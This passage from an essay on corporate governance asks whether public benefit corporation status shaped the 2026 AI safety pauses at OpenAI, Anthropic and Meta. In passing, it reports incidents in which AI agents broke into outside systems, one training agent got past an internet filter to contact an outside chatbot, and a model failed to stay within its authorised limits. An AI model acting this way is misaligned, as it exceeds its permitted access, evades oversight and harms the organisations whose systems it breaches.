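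A good objection to this argument is that the trust also takes votes away from investors, so it protects directors in a way that PBC status cannot. A Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard describes the combined arrangements as insulating Anthropic from investor pressure, and Ortutay reports that the company itself presents them as a defence of its mission against financial interests. Someone who trusted the founders completely and worried only about investors might therefore have liked the trust too. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, which makes it more plausible that management did not see them as much of a threat.

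Anthropic's trust is reasonable evidence that the company wanted to constrain its board to some extent as well as protect it. Fear of investors alone does not explain why Anthropic gave the trust's powers to people with no financial stake in the company, or why the trustees choose their own successors. A founder who wanted only protection would not normally give such powers to people who might later use them against him.

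Before the listing, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders just over half of the general vote, which suggests that protection was again a motive. In the filing, the company described them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. Someone who wanted the form to bind the founders would be reluctant to give them that much of the vote, for fear that even good founders may change when enough money is at stake. Anthropic did leave the trust in charge of most board seats, so its motives in 2026 were still mixed, but it was more worried about its new shareholders than about its founders.

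## Safety delays in practice and the pressures the law does not remove

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back work on AI models for safety reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic are PBCs and Meta is an ordinary corporation, so comparing their decisions gives a first, rough test of whether PBC status affects what a company does.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses followed accidents. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, which it announced on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

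OpenAI paused again that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

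OpenAI's most expensive decision was probably to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the closest real example of the kind of delay that PBC status should protect, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over test results.

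Anthropic had accidents of its own. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. (A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks.)

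The financial cost of these delays is unclear. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so shelving the successor cost it only the extra revenue a better model would have brought. Anthropic still released new models in September despite its pause, and The Tech Portal reports that the company's revenue rose 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third.

The two PBCs also made different trade-offs at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned customers that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic, which was close to publishing its prospectus, promised 85 per cent fewer interruptions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60 per cent fewer on cybersecurity. This doesn't show that Anthropic had become less careful, since it may only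 have removed false alarms. But their shared legal status evidently left each company free to decide how much inconvenience its customers should accept.

### Meta's delay and the missing lawsuits

Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in mid-September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He had a reason to mention it, because voluntary delays weaken the case for a rule requiring every company to slow down. Still, Meta is an ordinary corporation, and it did much the same thing as the two PBCs.

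Meta's directors would have had little trouble defending the delay, because an insecure model can drive away users and attract regulators. Zuckerberg also controls most of the shareholders' votes, so investors who wanted an earlier launch could not have replaced the board. Anthropic's founders and trustees now have similar protection from angry investors. At both companies, this protection comes from special shares, which an ordinary corporation can issue as easily as a PBC.

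No shareholder appears to have sued over any of these decisions at any of the three companies. At Meta, someone with only a few shares could have brought a derivative suit, so the lack of one suggests that shareholders seldom think a safety delay worth suing over when the company has a sensible explanation for it. PBC status may therefore not be why OpenAI and Anthropic avoided suits, although it did prevent anyone with less than 2 per cent of OpenAI, or of Anthropic before its listing, from suing over the balance that the directors struck.

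Anthropic's new public shareholders cannot bring a derivative suit over the August pause because they did not own stock at the time. Employees and earlier investors with enough shares still could.

An ordinary board could have given a business reason for every one of these decisions.

| Company | Decision | Trigger or stated reason | Possible business reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (PBC) | Training pauses in August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Avoiding claims from other victims |
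| OpenAI (PBC) | Wider pause in September | An agent that evaded a filter, or agents that probed government sites | Avoiding new restrictions from government |
| OpenAI (PBC) | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that did not reliably stay within its authority | Keeping customers' trust |
| Anthropic (PBC) | Pausing riskier training environments | Came after breaches of three organisations | Avoiding further breaches and the resulting claims |
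| Meta (ordinary corporation) | Delaying a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Protecting users and reputation |

Anthropic's prospectus would help an ordinary board make this argument. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports the prospectus's warning that accidents, government intervention and reputational damage become more likely if models develop faster than the company can put safeguards around them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another passage, which says the company may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". A board that waits to avoid those costs is acting in its shareholders' interests.

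### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to have in place as its models become more capable. The company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

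*Longitudinal review*, a critical survey of Anthropic's record, reports that the company said parts of its earlier theory of how the policy would work had failed. Anthropic now presents its main safety objectives as public goals instead of hard commitments. The condition about competitors suggests why. If a company level with its rivals stopped, they would take the lead, and they might be less careful. Dario Amodei made a related argument about the whole industry in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the industry does.

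Critics think Anthropic gave up a promise once it became expensive to keep. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the old pledge was the only line of the policy that worked as a brake, and objects that Anthropic will now grade itself against its own goals. The essay notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. By May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, so they had far more to lose from a pause.

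Anthropic's argument is a good one for dangers that any leading developer could cause. If three companies are about to build a model that can help someone make a weapon, one of them achieves little by stopping. The argument is weaker for dangers from Anthropic's own models, such as Claude breaking into a hospital's computers, because a pause at Anthropic removes those whatever its rivals do. The company could have kept the pledge for dangers of this kind.

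A company can drop a promise to pause and still pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused voluntarily within six months of the change, which the news site Transformer had covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). However, the August pause affected only some of Anthropic's training, and nobody could have objected under the policy if the company had continued that training.

The change in the policy is the best evidence that protecting directors from shareholders does little to make a company keep a commitment. Anthropic was a PBC before and after the change. Its directors had the same safe harbour in March as in January, and hardly any investor owned enough stock to sue them for pausing. Fear of shareholder suits is therefore a poor explanation for dropping the pledge, and competition is a much better one. The law also allowed the change, because a board that discusses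 all three interests and then decides to give up such a promise has done the balancing the law requires.

### Suits that the safe harbour does not stop

The safe harbour is no defence against claims by people whom a model injures. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it could face suits over such harm, CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the harm from a catastrophe could be so large that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover it. The threat of such suits pushes boards towards caution, at Google and Meta as much as at the PBCs.

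Federal securities law is a bigger gap in the protection, because shareholders can sue under it. People who bought stock in an offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement was false or misleading on an important point. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, although directors can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care. People who buy later on the exchange can sue under Rule 10b-5 if the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A Delaware statute about directors' duties is no defence to either claim, and shareholders do not need a minimum stake to bring one.

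Suppose an investor buys 100 Anthropic shares at the opening price of $111.50, after the company has announced that a new model passed safety tests it knew the model had failed. The model then causes an accident, the truth comes out, and the shares fall to $70, leaving her with a loss of $4,150. Her $11,150 of stock was far too little to let her sue over the balancing duty, but she can sue over the false announcement, both for herself and on behalf of other buyers.

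Securities law penalizes only the lie in this example, not the launch. If Anthropic had announced that it was releasing the model against its safety team's advice, she would have had no such claim. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be honest about safety, but also a reason to say less about it. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that Anthropic did not disclose in its prospectus how much it spends on safety research. Anthropic had said earlier that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July.

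On the day of the listing, Amodei promised in a message published by Hindustan Times that Anthropic would pace its training and launches, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business pressure. If Anthropic later rushed out a model, shareholders could claim that he had misled them. They would need evidence that he did not mean the promise when he made it, because abandoning a sincere intention is not usually fraud. His wording is also vague enough for him to claim that he was confident the model was safe.

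### Warnings to people who buy the shares

Anthropic's prospectus also gives the company some protection against securities suits, because it discloses to buyers in advance that the company may sacrifice profit. Besides warning about its public benefit purpose, Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" and says the returns are unclear, as Wang and Soni report. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, notes a further warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace the directors and managers.

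These warnings do not waive directors' duties under Delaware law, which the safe harbour deals with. They matter when a shareholder claims that she was deceived. Judges often reject a claim that a hopeful forecast was misleading if specific warnings came with it. (Congress has also written a version of this rule into statute, but it left out initial public offerings, so for the offering itself Anthropic would have to rely on the judges' version.)

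A company can lose the benefit of a risk warning if it says something *might* happen when it already has. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with such a claim against Facebook, now Meta, over the misuse of users' data. Anthropic's prospectus says its models could gain access to other organisations' systems, according to CBS News, and Claude models had already done so by then. But Anthropic had disclosed those breaches in July, so people who bought shares in November could hardly claim they had not known.

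The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic may not achieve its mission. "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," Anthropic writes in a passage quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article on the filing, the company adds that competitive pressure could pull it away from its mission and damage its culture. People who bought shares because they believed in the mission have therefore been warned too, so the prospectus, like the safe harbour, protects the company whether the board favours the mission or profit.

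An ordinary corporation could publish the same warnings. Google put its motto, "Don't be evil", in its 2004 prospectus, and Ortutay points out that the words were not legally binding. Anthropic's risk section is unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus for the public. He is right about the gap, but a prospectus exists to inform investors, and a longer one would not give the public a right to enforce anything.

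### Rivals, bills and staff

A director who is safe from lawsuits still has to keep the company in business. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that new models increase customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. The company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. Other chief executives also called for slower development that summer while their companies kept releasing models, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* observes.

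Customers can leave quickly if a rival pulls ahead. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. Revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz found this growth disappointing and blamed it partly on a period when the company's models compared poorly with rivals such as Astra. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom Ortutay interviewed, wonders whether American developers will relax their safeguards if Chinese competitors offer models that answer almost anything.

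An AI company must keep paying for computing power during a delay. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computers and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due. CNA reports that the company must make many of these payments however little of the capacity it uses. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. A safe harbour does little to relieve this pressure, as MPower's directors learned.

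For now Anthropic can afford to wait. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it has since raised about $105 billion more from the offering and the private sale of stock. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at next year's level, even without any revenue. The figures support Amodei's statement on the day of the listing that it put the company in a stronger financial position. But the payments will grow, and if revenue does not grow with them, Anthropic will need investors again.

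No law can make investors fund a company. Before OpenAI restructured, many investors turned it down because they disliked its structure. Anthropic's public shareholders can also sell their stock if they dislike a delay. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the value of employees' stock.

Employees who hold shares lose money if a safety delay lowers the share price. Those who are not founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal, while most existing holders have to keep their shares for up to 180 days. A researcher with 25,000 shares had about $2.8 million at the opening price and would lose nearly $280,000 if a delay pushed the price down by a tenth. She would lose the same amount if an accident caused that fall, so her shares do not always give her a reason to want a faster launch.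 But a delay affects the price as soon as it is announced, while the accident may never happen.

Pressure can also come from customers, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. The company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that one court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. PBC status should protect the directors if a shareholder sues over the lost business, but it gave the company no protection from the customer.

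### Other explanations for the pauses

A handful of decisions in one half-year can support only limited conclusions. The public hears about postponed launches but seldom about launches that a board approved against its safety team's advice. The companies also supplied most of the reasons for their decisions themselves. None of them has said that it expected a delay to leave its shareholders worse off, the situation where the PBC form makes the most difference.

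Founder control explains some of the caution. Zuckerberg can accept a delay at Meta without worrying about his job. The explanation fits Anthropic less well, because its founders got their 50.1 per cent of the vote only when the company listed, months after the August pause. It does not fit OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls.

OpenAI has been under much closer supervision from public officials than the other two. Two attorneys general had approved its restructuring on conditions, and if its directors were the ones who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, its charter required them to consider only the mission. It was also defending itself against Florida's lawsuit. A company in that position has good reason to shelve a model before someone orders it to.

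Liability may explain the delays best, because it applies to all three companies and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came soon after their models had broken into other people's systems. Any well-advised board would want to prevent a second break-in. The nonprofits' suit against the whole industry adds to the pressure.

Some of these people may simply believe the danger is real. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Wang and Soni report that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that it could kill humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Directors who believed this would want to delay a dangerous model under any corporate form, though PBC status would make it easier for them to explain why.

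Meta's delay suggests that a company does not need PBC status to pause, and Anthropic's dropped pledge shows that a PBC can abandon a promise to pause. Neither case shows whether PBC directors would wait when a launch was clearly profitable and no accident had frightened them. Kreps told Ortutay that "the real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The pauses of 2026 were a mild version of that test. In a harder one, a PBC would hold back its best model for months while rivals released theirs, and its directors would record that shareholders would never get the money back.
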